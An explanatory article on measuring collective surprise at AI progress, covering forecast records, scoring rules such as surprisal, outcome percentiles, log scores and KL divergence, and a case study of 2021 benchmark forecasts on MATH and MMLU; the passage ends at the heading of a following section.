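# Measuring Collective Surprise at AI Progress from Forecasts, Markets and Text

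## What collective surprise is and where it is recorded

Collective surprise at progress in artificial intelligence (AI) is the gap between what groups of people expected AI systems to do and what the systems did. The term also covers how people changed their minds and what they said afterwards. The groups include AI researchers, economists, hobby forecasters, traders, journalists and the general public. The gap matters partly because ministries, universities and companies plan around people's expectations of AI, and if those expectations have been wrong in the same direction for years, planners can adjust for it.

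The gap also bears on the long-running debate over whether AI is overhyped. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, argued that most people had expected too little of recent progress. Memory can't settle the debate, because hindsight bias pulls people's recollections of what they expected towards what then happened. Settling it requires records from before the event, and good ones are scarce. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, complained that public debate about AI rarely produces forecasts precise enough to be proved wrong.

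### Three things that go by the name of surprise

Researchers who study surprise in the brain have not agreed on how to define it. *A taxonomy of surprise definitions* (Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner, 2022) collects 18 mathematical definitions and sorts them by what they measure. In its opening example, a person expects a warm morning because of the weather forecast, then opens the curtains on fresh snow. The person may feel surprise because the expectation was wrong, or because the forecast now deserves less trust. The first is a mismatch between a prediction and an observation, while the second is the size of a change in belief.

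The feeling of surprise is also distinct from a mistaken expectation. The philosophers Baras and Na'aman point out in *What Makes Something Surprising?* that a colleague who says she was surprised to find no traffic usually means only that she had expected some. If she describes walking into her own surprise party, she is reporting an emotion.

*Forecast surprise* is how unlikely an AI outcome was according to forecasts that people recorded before it happened. A *revision* is a change in forecasts after new evidence. *Expressed surprise* is the surprise that people show in what they write or say after an event, whether or not they ever recorded a forecast. People often call all three "surprise", but they can differ widely.

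Forty members of a forecasting club follow a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks on which developers score their AI systems. This one has 200 mathematics problems. Every January, the members write down what they expect the best score to be in December. This January, they collectively considered a score near 40% most likely and gave a 4% chance to any score above 70%.

Suppose a company posts a score of 74% in December. That is a large forecast surprise relative to the club's January numbers. A week later, engineers find that the test problems had leaked into the system's training data. The posted score still counts under the club's rules, but the members see no reason to change their forecasts for the following year, and no newspaper covers the story.

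Or suppose the best score is 41%, close to what the members forecast, but page 60 of a technical report mentions that the company trained the system for a twentieth of the usual cost. The members raise next year's forecast from 55% to 75%, even though this year's was accurate. Now suppose instead that the score is 41%, the report contains nothing new and next year's forecasts don't change, but the company releases a video of a tearful ten-year-old learning fractions with the system's help. Newspapers use words like "stunning" for a week, though hardly any of the people writing had an expectation to compare the video with.

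Real events mix these, and not always in the expected order. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes forecasts of advanced AI, released *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. In it they moved their forecast of when AI will be able to replace the best human AI researchers to an earlier date. The event had not happened, so there was no outcome to score. They did so because of an estimate of how much AI was already speeding up one company's research, a speed-up they called "very unexpected".

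### What a recorded forecast contains

To record how unlikely an outcome is, a forecaster has to give more than a single guess. A forecast distribution spreads 100% of probability over all the possible outcomes. For example, Metaculus, a website where members of the public post forecasts, has a question called *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), about the seven mathematical problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers prizes. In June 2026, the pooled forecast of the 17 people who had answered gave a 26.5% chance to a date before 2030 and a 7.3% chance to a date after January 2070. The median, the point with half the probability on either side, was December 2035, and a quarter of the probability lay beyond August 2045. The median alone would not have shown that the forecast was spread over decades.

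Once the outcome is known, a scorer can convert the probability forecasters gave it into a score called surprisal, or calculate its outcome percentile, which is the share of the forecast distribution that lay below the result.

People also use "median" for the middle member of a group, and the two uses are easy to confuse. If five experts give 2029, 2031, 2034, 2040 and 2060 as their own median dates, the median expert is the one who said 2034. Combining forecasts in this way can hide disagreement. If half a group gives an event a 5% chance and the other half gives it 95%, the average is 50%, so neither outcome looks surprising, even though half the group will turn out to be badly wrong. The size of a collective surprise therefore depends partly on how someone combines the individual forecasts.

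Forecasting questions are resolved, or settled, by their stated criteria, which can differ from what people took the questions to mean. Murphy and colleagues asked their panel how likely AI is to solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's Millennium Prize problems by 2027, 2030 and 2040, and left the institute to decide what counted as solved. Under its *Millennium Prize Rules*, a solution can win only after publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland, a professional forecaster and co-author of the panel study, put the chance at 2% by 2027, because of the two-year wait, and 40% by 2030.

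Mayland's 2% was a forecast about the committee's timetable, and anyone who read it as a view of what AI could do by 2027 would have misread it. Even if a proof appeared in the autumn of 2026 and convinced every specialist within weeks, it could not count before the autumn of 2028, and the 2% would still turn out to be a very good forecast. The Metaculus question instead requires that the AI system work independently and that a peer-reviewed journal publish the result. A proof that humans and AI produced together might therefore settle the panel's question as a yes and leave the Metaculus question open. Mayland warns that with a badly defined question "you might get 100 people forecasting 100 different questions". Murphy and colleagues had to drop one of their questions, on the use of AI in school lessons, because so many people had misunderstood it.

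Forecasters are calibrated if events happen about as often as their stated probabilities imply, so that about one in five of the things they call 20% likely happens. Calibration cannot be checked on a single forecast. A superforecaster is a person with a proven record of accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments. Murphy and colleagues use the word for people who did very well on the public site Good Judgment Open, or who finished in the top 2% in a year of a tournament sponsored by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services. These contests dealt mainly with geopolitics, so the title is evidence of good judgement about the world but only weak evidence of knowledge about AI. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) includes a warning that the word does not mean "a prophet who predicts everything perfectly".

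### Four kinds of record

People's expectations of AI, and their reactions to it, are recorded in surveys (including expert panels), forecasting tournaments, markets and text. In a survey, researchers choose whom to ask and when. Most surveys of AI experts have gone to authors at the leading AI conferences, who answer once. When respondents are paid, the amount usually hasn't depended on how careful their answers were. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, lists among the weaknesses framing effects (answers shift with the wording of a question), anchoring (answers drift towards any number people have just seen) and selection bias (those who reply may differ from those who don't).

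If the average answer changes between two separate surveys, either opinions changed or different people replied. An expert panel removes this ambiguity by surveying the same people repeatedly. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute started in June 2025, puts monthly questions to 339 experts from computer science, economics, industry and policy, and to groups of superforecasters and members of the public. The institute ties part of the reward to accuracy once questions resolve. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) repeated a question from the first round nine months later. Because 264 of the experts and superforecasters answered both times, any change in that group's answers reflects a change of opinion.

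Refusals are still a problem. The organisers listed 1,640 people in the AI industry, and 57 of them completed a survey. Murphy and colleagues reweight the answers so that the respondents resemble the original target group on observed traits, but this cannot correct for unobserved ones, such as a conviction that forecasting AI is a waste of time. Also, if two large announcements fall between the panel's monthly rounds, the answers will not show which of them changed people's minds.

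Forecasting tournaments are open to anyone who wants to enter. Organisers write the questions, entrants submit probabilities that they can usually change until a question closes, and a formula ranks the entrants once the answers are known. Rankings, and sometimes prize money, reward accuracy, but this incentive is strongest for questions that resolve soon and weak for those that resolve as late as 2040. Entrants are also self-selected and tend to enjoy forecasting. A larger limitation is that tournaments only collect forecasts on questions somebody thought to ask. Baras and Na'aman imagine meeting a pink elephant on their daily walk through a botanical garden. They had never considered the possibility, and they should be extremely surprised. A tournament would have no forecast for such an event, so an ability that nobody thought to ask about can appear without producing any forecast surprise.

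In a prediction market, people buy and sell contracts that pay, say, one dollar if an event happens. A price of 7 cents implies that traders consider the event roughly 7% likely. Share prices also reflect expectations about AI, mixed with everything else that affects a company's value. Because traders risk their own money and can act at any minute, prices can show when expectations changed far more precisely than a monthly questionnaire can. But a price doesn't reveal traders' reasons or how much their views differ, and in a market with few traders, a single large order can be mistaken for the opinion of a crowd. Atanasov, Witkowski and Mellers (2024) compared prediction markets with prediction polls, another way to pool judgements, in which forecasters state their probabilities directly and the organiser combines them.

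Everything else is text, such as posts, news stories, interviews and testimony. Anyone can contribute, nearly always after the event, and the rewards are attention and reputation, which depend little on accuracy. Ajeya Cotra's *Language models surprised us* (2023) begins with words journalists had used for ChatGPT, including "breathtaking" and "dazzling", then checks that impression against forecasting contests, surveys and experts' remarks. Croxton (2026), *‘I was seriously wrong’*, is a news story about superintelligent AI with an admission of error in its headline. Phrases like this don't include a probability, so "seriously wrong" could describe someone who had given the event a 30% chance or a 0.1% chance.

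Text also covers some subjects more than others. Baras and Na'aman argue that surprise is fitting only when a fact is both unexpected and significant to the person, whether that significance is personal, moral, aesthetic or epistemic. A doubled score on an obscure chemistry test may amaze a few dozen chemists, while a chatbot that can write a passable wedding speech will have millions of people talking. People who expected an advance mostly write nothing about it. One useful exception is the written reasoning that Murphy and colleagues collect with each numerical forecast before the events occur, which came to 1.7 million words in the first three rounds.

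### Early, late and merely unlikely

AI progress can surprise people in either direction: a system can reach a score years ahead of the forecasts, or a milestone that people confidently expected can fail to arrive. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compared measurable progress with a detailed scenario that Lifland and Kokotajlo, who wrote the paper, had helped publish the year before, and found that progress had been slower than the scenario predicted. Nine months later, both were among the forecasters who moved their dates forward. Mayland's method considers both kinds of surprise. Before he settled on a forecast for driverless cars' share of American ride-hailing trips, he imagined that his guess had been too low because regulators had been lenient and Tesla had converted its existing cars quickly. He then imagined that it had been too high because an accident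 had set off a backlash.

AI systems that arrive earlier than expected are better documented than those that fail to arrive on time. An early arrival has a dated press release and attracts public attention. When a system fails to arrive, a deadline passes and a question resolves as "no", but the people who promised it have usually moved on to another subject. Panels and tournaments with fixed dates record both kinds of error, while text mostly records early arrivals. A count of amazed headlines will therefore lean towards "faster than expected" even in years when forecasters err equally in both directions.

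An unlikely event is not, by itself, evidence of a bad forecast. Suppose perfectly calibrated forecasters give each of 20 unrelated events a 5% chance. The probability that at least one of them happens is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. With 100 such events it is above 99%, and on average five will happen. Newspaper readers hear only about the events that happen. *Rare Event Syndrome*, an article on Statistics.com, uses the same reasoning to explain how a woman won a state lottery jackpot twice. The odds against any one named person doing so are enormous, but the odds that it happens to somebody, somewhere, at some time are surprisingly good. The calculation is harder for AI because its events are related. One new training method can raise scores on a dozen benchmarks in a month, so treating each score as a separate surprise would count the same surprise twelve times.

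Some unlikely events give nobody a reason to change their mind. *Human Perception of Surprise* (Chhibber, Syed and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a black cat sitting on a white bench. Seeing one is improbable on any given walk, but the walker learns nothing new from it. *Seeing Patterns in Randomness* (Maguire, Moser and colleagues, 2018) argues that observations are surprising when they undermine the model a person was using and point to some other cause. For forecasts, this means an outcome counts against a method only if some rival method gave that outcome a higher probability.

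Suppose the invented club's members are 90% confident in their usual method, which gave a 5% chance of a December score above 70%, and 10% confident in a rival method, which gave a 60% chance. If the score is above 70% and this time nobody finds a leak, their confidence in the rival method should rise to (0.1 × 0.6) ÷ (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.05), or about 57%. If the rival method had also given a 5% chance, the same score would have left their confidence at 90% and 10%, however much surprise the newspapers expressed.

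## How to score the surprise in a forecast

In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the yearly contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. In a forecasting tournament three years earlier, superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by then, and specialists in the subject had given it 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The formulas below measure how surprised each group was.

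### Surprisal, and the surprise to expect anyway

Surprisal turns the probability p that a forecaster gave to the actual outcome into bits:

s = −log₂ p

An outcome the forecaster thought certain has a surprisal of 0 bits, and one given a 50% chance has 1 bit. Each further halving of the probability adds another bit, so there is no upper limit. The superforecasters' 2.3% comes to about 5.4 bits, slightly more than the 5 bits for a fair coin landing heads five times in a row. The specialists' 8.6% comes to about 3.5 bits.

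The logarithm also lets a scorer add surprises, as *Leveraged Learning* (2026) explains. If a forecaster gives two unrelated events probabilities of 10% and 25%, the chance of both is 2.5%. The two surprisals, 3.3 and 2.0 bits, add up to the 5.3 bits of the joint event. This works only if the events are unrelated, and AI results from the same year seldom are.

Taken alone, surprisal has an odd consequence. Roll a fair die with 64 sides and whatever number comes up had a probability of 1 in 64, or 6 bits. That is more than the Olympiad result, yet nobody would gasp at a 37. The roller knew beforehand that something with a probability of 1 in 64 was bound to happen. To allow for this, a scorer works out how much surprisal the forecaster should have expected on average, a quantity called entropy:

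H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

The sum runs over all possible outcomes. For the superforecasters there were two, gold or no gold, so H = 0.023 × 5.44 + 0.977 × 0.03, or about 0.16 bits. They got 5.4 bits of surprise, an excess of 5.3 over what they expected. The die's entropy and surprisal are both 6 bits, so its excess is zero. *How to read probability distributions as statements about process* (2014) gives the same reasoning, that when all values are equally likely, no value can be more surprising than another.

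A calibrated forecaster's excess surprisal averages zero over many questions. Had AI systems missed gold, the superforecasters' surprisal would have been 0.03 bits, 0.12 bits less than they expected. If 2.3% was the right probability, they would get that small negative excess about 42 times in 43 and a large positive excess once. The Olympiad result could have been that one time. But subtracting expected surprisal makes long runs of questions comparable. Without it, a group that forecast highly uncertain questions would look worse than a group that forecast easy ones, however good its judgement was.

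The mathematician Warren Weaver made much the same correction in 1948 by dividing instead of subtracting. His surprise index, Σ pᵢ² ÷ p, is the probability the forecaster should expect to have given the outcome, divided by p, the probability they did give it. A value of 1 means no surprise. Williamson, Almond and Mislevy (2013) used the index in *Model Criticism of Bayesian Networks with Latent Variables* to look for errors in models of students' knowledge.

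| Forecast | Probability of what happened | Surprisal (bits) | Entropy (bits) | Excess (bits) | Weaver's index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, AI gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 5.4 | 0.16 | 5.3 | 42 |
| Specialists, AI gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 3.5 | 0.42 | 3.1 | 10 |
| Fair die with 64 sides | 1.6% | 6.0 | 6.0 | 0 | 1 |

### Where the outcome fell in the forecast

Many questions about AI have a number for an answer, such as the best score on a benchmark at the end of the year. For these, a scorer can calculate the outcome percentile:

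u = F(y)

The outcome percentile is F(y), the probability the forecaster gave to results at or below the actual result y. Suppose a forecaster's median for a benchmark score is 41%, and they give a 4% chance to a score above 70%. A score of 74% then has an outcome percentile above 0.96, and a score of 41% has one of 0.5. Unlike surprisal, the percentile shows whether the result was higher or lower than the forecaster expected.

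Whole-number answers need a small adjustment. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance that an AI system solves at most three of the six Olympiad problems and a 70% chance that it solves at most four. If it solves four, any value between 0.5 and 0.7 is defensible. The usual remedy, included in *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022), is to pick a value in that range at random.

A single percentile proves little, but many together can show whether forecasters are calibrated. If they are, a tenth of outcomes should fall below the forecasts' 10th percentile, another tenth between the 10th and the 20th, and so on, so a histogram of the percentiles should be flat. Wu and Griffin (2026), in *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions*, describe what departures from a flat histogram mean. Bars that rise or fall steadily from one end to the other are a sign of bias. A U shape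 means that the forecasts were too narrow, so too many outcomes landed in the tails, and a hump in the middle means that they were too wide.

With a few dozen questions, the bars are never quite level, and a tester needs a rule for how much unevenness chance would produce. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test is the usual one. The tester sorts the percentile values and, at every point between 0 and 1, compares the share of values at or below that point with the point itself. About 30% of the values should be at or below 0.3, for example. The test statistic is the widest gap. For N independent questions, the gap has to exceed roughly

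√( ln(2/α) ÷ 2N )

where α is the rate of false alarms the tester will accept, a formula given in *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026). At a rate of 5%, the gap must exceed 0.43 with 10 questions, 0.30 with 20 and 0.16 with 69.

Those thresholds are high. Suppose that 16 of 20 outcomes come in above the forecasters' median. Only 20% of the percentiles then lie below 0.5, instead of the expected 50%. If that gap of 0.30 is the widest, it falls just short of what the test can detect. Yet 20 flips of a fair coin would split at least as unevenly as 16 to 4 only about 1% of the time. *Financial density forecasts* (2018) notes the same weakness in small samples and uses a test by the economist Jeremy Berkowitz. His test converts each percentile to the matching point on a normal curve, then checks whether the results have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and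 whether each value is unrelated to the one before. It detects bias more readily but can miss other distortions. Neither test is reliable when the errors on different questions are linked.

Before pooling questions, a scorer also has to make a high percentile mean faster progress on all of them. Suppose a benchmark score comes in at the 95th percentile of the forecast, and the cost of running a system comes in at the 5th. Both results mean that AI progressed faster than people expected. Unadjusted, the two values average 0.5 and look like errors in opposite directions, or like the U shape of forecasts that were too narrow. The scorer can correct this by replacing u with 1 − u on every question where a lower number or an earlier date means faster progress.

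*Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) does this for a tournament that Javier Prieto's employer, the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, commissioned from Metaculus. Prieto reversed the questions on perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts text, and then tested all the percentiles together. By June 2023, 69 of the 111 questions had a clear answer, and he found no departure from an even spread using the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. When he split the questions by subject, he found that forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated the growth of computing power and of the number of research papers. These two errors had largely offset each other in the pooled test.

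Prieto's percentiles also show that the Metaculus forecasters were far too sure that low values wouldn't occur, an error that a check for bias alone would miss. When the forecast was too optimistic, the true value was more likely to fall below the 10th percentile than between the 10th and the 50th. If the forecasts had been calibrated, it should have fallen between the 10th and the 50th four times as often as below the 10th.

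### The log score and the range of a question

Forecasting sites rank people by the log score, ln p, where p is the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. The superforecasters' 2.3% gives a score of −3.8. The log score is surprisal with the sign flipped and in a different unit.

The log score is popular because it is "proper", which means that forecasters get the best score on average by stating what they believe. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* illustrates this with someone who must forecast whether a fair die will show a six. If her score were simply the probability she gave to the actual result, she would average 0.72 by stating her true belief of 17% and 0.80 by pretending that it was 5%. Under the log score, she averages −0.45 by stating 17% and −0.54 by stating 5%. This matters because surprise is measured against what people believed, and an improper scoring rule rewards them for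 reporting something else.

The log score has to be adapted for numerical questions, because a forecast spread smoothly over every possible benchmark score gives any exact value, such as 41.0000%, a probability of zero. Scorers therefore use the density, which is the probability per unit close to the outcome. On Metaculus, the unit depends on the range that the question's author chose, and a flat forecast across that range scores 0.

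Suppose the forecaster's density at the outcome was 5% per percentage point and the question allowed answers from 0 to 100. A flat forecast would have put 1% on each point, so the forecaster's density was five times higher and the score is ln 5, or 1.6. If the question's author had set the range from 0 to 50, the flat forecast would have put 2% on each point. The forecaster's unchanged forecast, provided it lay entirely below 50, would then score ln 2.5, or 0.9, for the same outcome.

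That makes averages across different sets of questions hard to compare. Prieto reported an average log score of 0.701 for the AI tournament against 2.17 for all resolved numerical questions on Metaculus. These scores correspond to about twice the density of a flat forecast at the true answer for the AI questions, and nearly nine times for the site as a whole. Some of that gap may reflect the difficulty of forecasting AI, and some may come from how wide the question writers made the ranges. Muehlbacher, commenting on Prieto's analysis, pointed out that many of the AI questions had closed more than a year before their answers were known.

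He also warned against a simpler statistic in the same analysis, that about 70% of the forecasts beat the flat one. Even a perfect forecast of the sum of two dice beats a flat forecast only two-thirds of the time. It loses when a rarer total, such as 2 or 12, comes up, because it gave that total less probability than the flat forecast did.

Surprisal calculated over binned answers has the same problem. With one-point bins, the forecast above gives the winning bin 5%, a surprisal of 4.3 bits. If a ten-point bin around the outcome held 40% of the probability, the surprisal would be only 1.3 bits. Subtracting the entropy removes most of the difference, because halving the width of already narrow bins adds about one bit to both the surprisal and the entropy.

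Sites also limit how large a surprise they will record. Metaculus keeps yes-or-no forecasts between 0.1% and 99.9%, so no single outcome can register more than about 10 bits of surprise. It also adds a small uniform density to every numerical forecast to prevent extreme scores. If the answer falls outside the question's range, Metaculus scores only the total probability that the forecaster placed beyond that end of the range, so a benchmark result just above the upper limit gets the same score as one at double the limit.

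The log score also gives no credit for being close. Someone who put all her probability between 35% and 40% does as badly on an outcome of 42% as on an outcome of 90%, if she gave both the same negligible density. Scorers who want to credit near misses can use the continuous ranked probability score:

CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1[y ≤ z])² dz

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) adds up the squared distance between the forecaster's cumulative probability curve and a step that jumps from 0 to 1 at the true answer. A lower score is better, and the score is in the units of the question. Wu and Griffin describe the CRPS as less sensitive to the tails than the log score. This makes it steadier for ranking forecasters but less useful for measuring surprise, because big surprises fall in the tails.

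### Lead time, and events that have not happened

When a question asks for a date, the simplest measure of surprise is lead time, the number of years by which an event came before the median forecast date. It is easy to explain, which is probably why arguments about AI timelines rely on it so heavily. But it doesn't account for how sure the forecasters were.

The Metaculus forecast for an AI solution to a Millennium Prize problem has a median of December 2035. If the question resolved in December 2028, the lead time would be seven years. But the forecasters gave a 26.5% chance to a date before 2030, so a solution in that period would have a surprisal of only 1.9 bits. By contrast, a forecaster might be nearly certain that an AI system will pass some professional exam between 2030 and 2032, and give a 1% chance of a pass before 2029. A pass in 2028 would then have a lead time of only about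 three years but a surprisal of 6.6 bits.

A more serious error comes from averaging only the events that have already happened. Suppose that in 2020 a group forecast ten milestones, with median dates from 2024 to 2033, and in 2026 somebody averages the lead times of those that have happened. A milestone with a median of 2032 can only be in that average if it came early, so the average will lean towards "faster than expected" even when the forecasters were perfectly calibrated.

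Statisticians call such cases censored, and they can still be scored. Let F(T) be the probability the forecaster gave to the event happening by today's date, T. If the event has happened, the surprisal is −log₂ F(T). The Olympiad figures use this formula, with July 2025 as T. If it hasn't happened, the surprisal is −log₂(1 − F(T)). A forecaster who gave a 60% chance to an event that still hasn't happened has a surprisal of 1.3 bits. If she gave it an 80% chance of happening by a year from now and it doesn't, her surprisal will rise to 2.3 bits. A scorer can also add up F(T) over all the milestones to get the number that the forecasts implied would have happened by now. If the sum is four and seven have happened, progress has been faster than forecast.

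Yes-or-no questions with a deadline have a similar asymmetry. Metaculus gives the example of whether humans will land on the Moon again before 2030. That question can resolve as yes whenever a landing happens, but as no only at the deadline. Suppose a hundred such questions about AI have a 2030 deadline, each with a well-judged forecast of 30%. By the end of 2026, perhaps fifteen have resolved, all as yes. Scoring only those fifteen would make the forecasts look much too low.

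Metaculus guards against a related problem in its rankings. It averages each forecaster's score over the whole planned life of a question, and if the question resolves early, the remaining time counts as zero. Without this rule, forecasters could raise their scores by starting near 100%, when only a yes could resolve the question, and lowering their forecasts as the deadline approached.

### When many people forecast

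All of these formulas apply to a single forecast, but a crowd makes many. Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 1% chance, another gives it 50%, and the event happens. Averaging their probabilities first gives a pooled forecast of 25.5%, which has a surprisal of about 2.0 bits. Scoring each forecaster first gives 6.6 bits and 1.0 bit, an average of about 3.8 bits.

The gap of about 1.8 bits measures the forecasters' disagreement. The pooled figure can never be higher than the average of the individual figures, and the two are equal only if everyone gave the same probability. Which to use depends on the purpose. The pooled 2.0 bits is the surprise of a minister who had consulted both forecasters and trusted them equally. The 3.8 bits is the forecasters' average surprise, though neither was surprised by that amount.

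Many organisers use the median instead of the mean, with good reason. In the tournament with the Olympiad question, the Forecasting Research Institute found that the median forecast improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over individual forecasters. But the median can leave out a minority's view entirely. If five people give an event 1%, 1%, 2%, 50% and 50%, the median is 2%, or 5.6 bits of surprise if the event happens, while the mean is 20.8%, or 2.3 bits. A headline could correctly give the group's forecast as 2% even though two of the five thought the event as likely as not.

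Pooling whole distributions makes the forecast wider. According to Wu and Griffin, the pool's variance equals the average variance of the individual forecasts plus the variance of their means, a term that comes purely from disagreement. Even if every forecaster is calibrated, the pool is generally too wide, so outcomes bunch in its middle percentiles. An outcome in the far tail of a pooled forecast is therefore stronger evidence of a collective mistake than an outcome at the same percentile of one person's forecast would be of an individual mistake.

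The percentile and the surprisal of a pool can also disagree. Suppose one forecaster expects a benchmark score of 30 and the other expects 70, each with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of 5 points. The actual score is 50. Half of the pooled probability lies below 50, so the outcome percentile is 0.5, which indicates no surprise. But both forecasters considered a score near 50 very unlikely, so its surprisal is about 15 bits with one-point bins.

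### How far beliefs moved

None of these measures records whether anyone learned something from the event. For that, researchers compare beliefs before and after it with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, which measures in bits how far a probability distribution P departs from another, Q:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ Pᵢ log₂ (Pᵢ ÷ Qᵢ)

Itti and Baldi's *Bayesian Surprise Attracts Human Attention* defines surprise as the KL divergence between a person's beliefs after an observation (P) and before it (Q). The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. Its unit is the "wow", and one wow corresponds to a doubling of belief in a single hypothesis.

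For the forecasting club in the previous section, a score above 70% should move members' confidence in the rival method from 10% to 57%, and their confidence in the usual one from 90% to 43%. The Bayesian surprise is 0.57 × log₂(0.57 ÷ 0.10) + 0.43 × log₂(0.43 ÷ 0.90), or about 1.0 bit. If the score had a 5% probability under both methods, its surprisal would be 4.3 bits and its Bayesian surprise would be zero. For this reason, Itti and Baldi warn against treating every outlier as a surprise.

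Researchers tested whether Bayesian surprise attracts the eye by tracking the gaze of eight people as they watched television clips and video games. The viewers shifted their gaze to places on the screen with more Bayesian surprise than average 72% of the time, and 84% of the time when all the viewers of a clip looked at the same spot. A light that blinks continually shows how the measures differ. It always stands out from a still background, but it surprises the viewer only for a moment. Monthly news of record scores on AI benchmarks might work in a similar way.

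The order of the two distributions affects the result, so anyone who reports a Bayesian surprise should state the order. Modirshanechi and colleagues put the earlier beliefs first, which makes the club's surprise 0.7 bits instead of 1.0. For beliefs about a fixed state of affairs, their version equals the average surprisal under the separate hypotheses minus the surprisal under all of them combined.

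That is the same subtraction as the one for the two forecasters at 1% and 50%. Suppose the minister treats each forecaster as a hypothesis and trusts them equally at the start. After the event, the minister's trust should shift to about 2% in the first and 98% in the second. The KL divergence from equal trust to that new split is about 1.8 bits, the same as the gap between the pooled score and the average individual score. The more a group's members disagreed beforehand, the more people can learn from an outcome about whom to believe.

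KL divergence also measures how much poor calibration lowers a forecaster's score. Wu and Griffin show that the average log score a forecaster loses by departing from the true probabilities equals the KL divergence between the distribution of outcome percentiles and a uniform distribution. If 70% of outcomes reliably landed in the upper half of a group's forecast distributions, the group would be losing at least 0.12 bits per question, which it could recover by shifting its forecasts upwards.

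One weakness of Bayesian surprise is what *Mutual Information Surprise* (2025) calls "posterior stubbornness". As evidence accumulates and beliefs become firmer, each new observation changes them less, so the measure shrinks even if the observations are strange. A person who refuses to change her mind would register no Bayesian surprise. *Balancing New Against Old Information* (2016) describes an alternative that corrects for confidence, so that if two people gave an event the same low probability, the more committed one counts as more surprised.

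Surveys and tournaments collect people's forecasts but rarely their hypotheses, so a researcher usually has to compare the forecasts themselves, before and after an event. In the club's case, a rise in next year's forecast from 55% to 75% gives a KL divergence of about 0.12 bits, with the later forecast as the first argument.

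## Benchmark forecasts made before 2023 and what happened

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, opened a forecasting contest on Hypermind, a site that pays forecasters according to the accuracy of their probabilities. Entrants forecast the best score that any AI system would reach on each of four benchmarks by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Between 60 and 70 people took part. AI researchers rarely put their predictions on record, as Ajeya Cotra points out, so much of the evidence on what people expected before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 comes from contests like this one.

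Two of the benchmarks test language models. MATH consists of problems from high-school mathematics competitions, and the system has to produce each answer itself. When the benchmark came out in January 2021, the best system solved about 7% of the problems. Computer science students solved between 40% and 90%, though they had only an hour for 20 problems and did the arithmetic by hand. MMLU is a collection of multiple-choice exams, from high-school level to professional qualifications. Guessing scores about 25%, GPT-3 had reached 44%, and an expert in each subject would score about 90%.

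The other two benchmarks test vision. On Something Something v2, a system has to recognise what is happening in video clips. On the robust version of CIFAR-10, an image collection, it has to recognise pictures that someone has altered slightly in order to fool it. This is how the forecasts for the first deadline turned out:

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Best score in June 2022 | Inside the forecasters' 90% interval? |
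|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | No |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | No |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | Yes |
| CIFAR-10, altered images | 70.4% | 66.6% | Yes |

A 90% interval is the range that forecasters think has a 90% chance of containing the answer. If they are calibrated and the four results are unrelated, two or more will fall outside their intervals about 5% of the time. Two misses in four are therefore only moderate evidence against the forecasters. The size of the misses is better evidence. On MATH, the forecasters expected the best score to rise by about 6 points, and it rose by 43. On MMLU, they expected a rise of 13 points, and it rose by more than 23.

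Systems scored below the forecast only on the altered images. This worried Steinhardt because resistance to being fooled is a safety property, and it was improving more slowly than forecasters expected while the systems' abilities were improving faster than they expected.

### How much of the miss was luck

Nearly all of the forecast error on MATH came from one paper, which presented Minerva, a language model with extra training on mathematical text. The paper came out on 29 June 2022, one day before the deadline. Until then, the best published score was about 7%, although Cotra notes an unpublished result of around 20%. If the paper had come out two days later, the official answer would have been about 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high.

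The forecasts for later years rule out luck as the main explanation for the miss. The forecasters had predicted 21% for June 2023, 31% for June 2024 and 52% for June 2025. Minerva came within two points of the 2025 forecast in 2022, and by June 2023 the best score was 69.6%. If the Minerva paper had come out slightly later, the miss would have been postponed by a year. Steinhardt's decision to ask about four years in a row made the evidence much stronger, because the result of a contest with only one deadline would have depended far more on the publication date.

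The forecasters may not have tried very hard, because the prize pool was $5,000 per benchmark over four years, or about $80 per entrant ($20 for each yearly forecast). Hypermind's software also limited how wide a distribution people could enter, so some entrants may have looked more certain than they were. Eli Lifland, who published his predictions for the contest, thought there was a 40% chance that his MMLU interval would have contained the answer without this limit. For MATH, he was 90% sure that the result would still have been above his 95th percentile.

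Steinhardt had also commissioned a forecast that low pay and clumsy software can't explain. He paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a forecasting group he chose for its track record and interest in AI, and its members could draw any distribution they liked. Minerva's 50.3% on MATH in 2022 was at about the 75th percentile of their forecast for 2026, so they had given only about a 25% chance to a higher score four years later.

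The contest includes no forecasts from a representative group of AI researchers. Steinhardt believed they would have done worse than the Hypermind entrants, and his own reaction in 2021 is some evidence of this. When he saw the 52% forecast for 2025, he wrote that he was "not sure the top end of my range would have included 50%". But he hadn't recorded a range, so nobody can score it. He based his view of his colleagues on informal conversations and revised it a year later.

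### The second round

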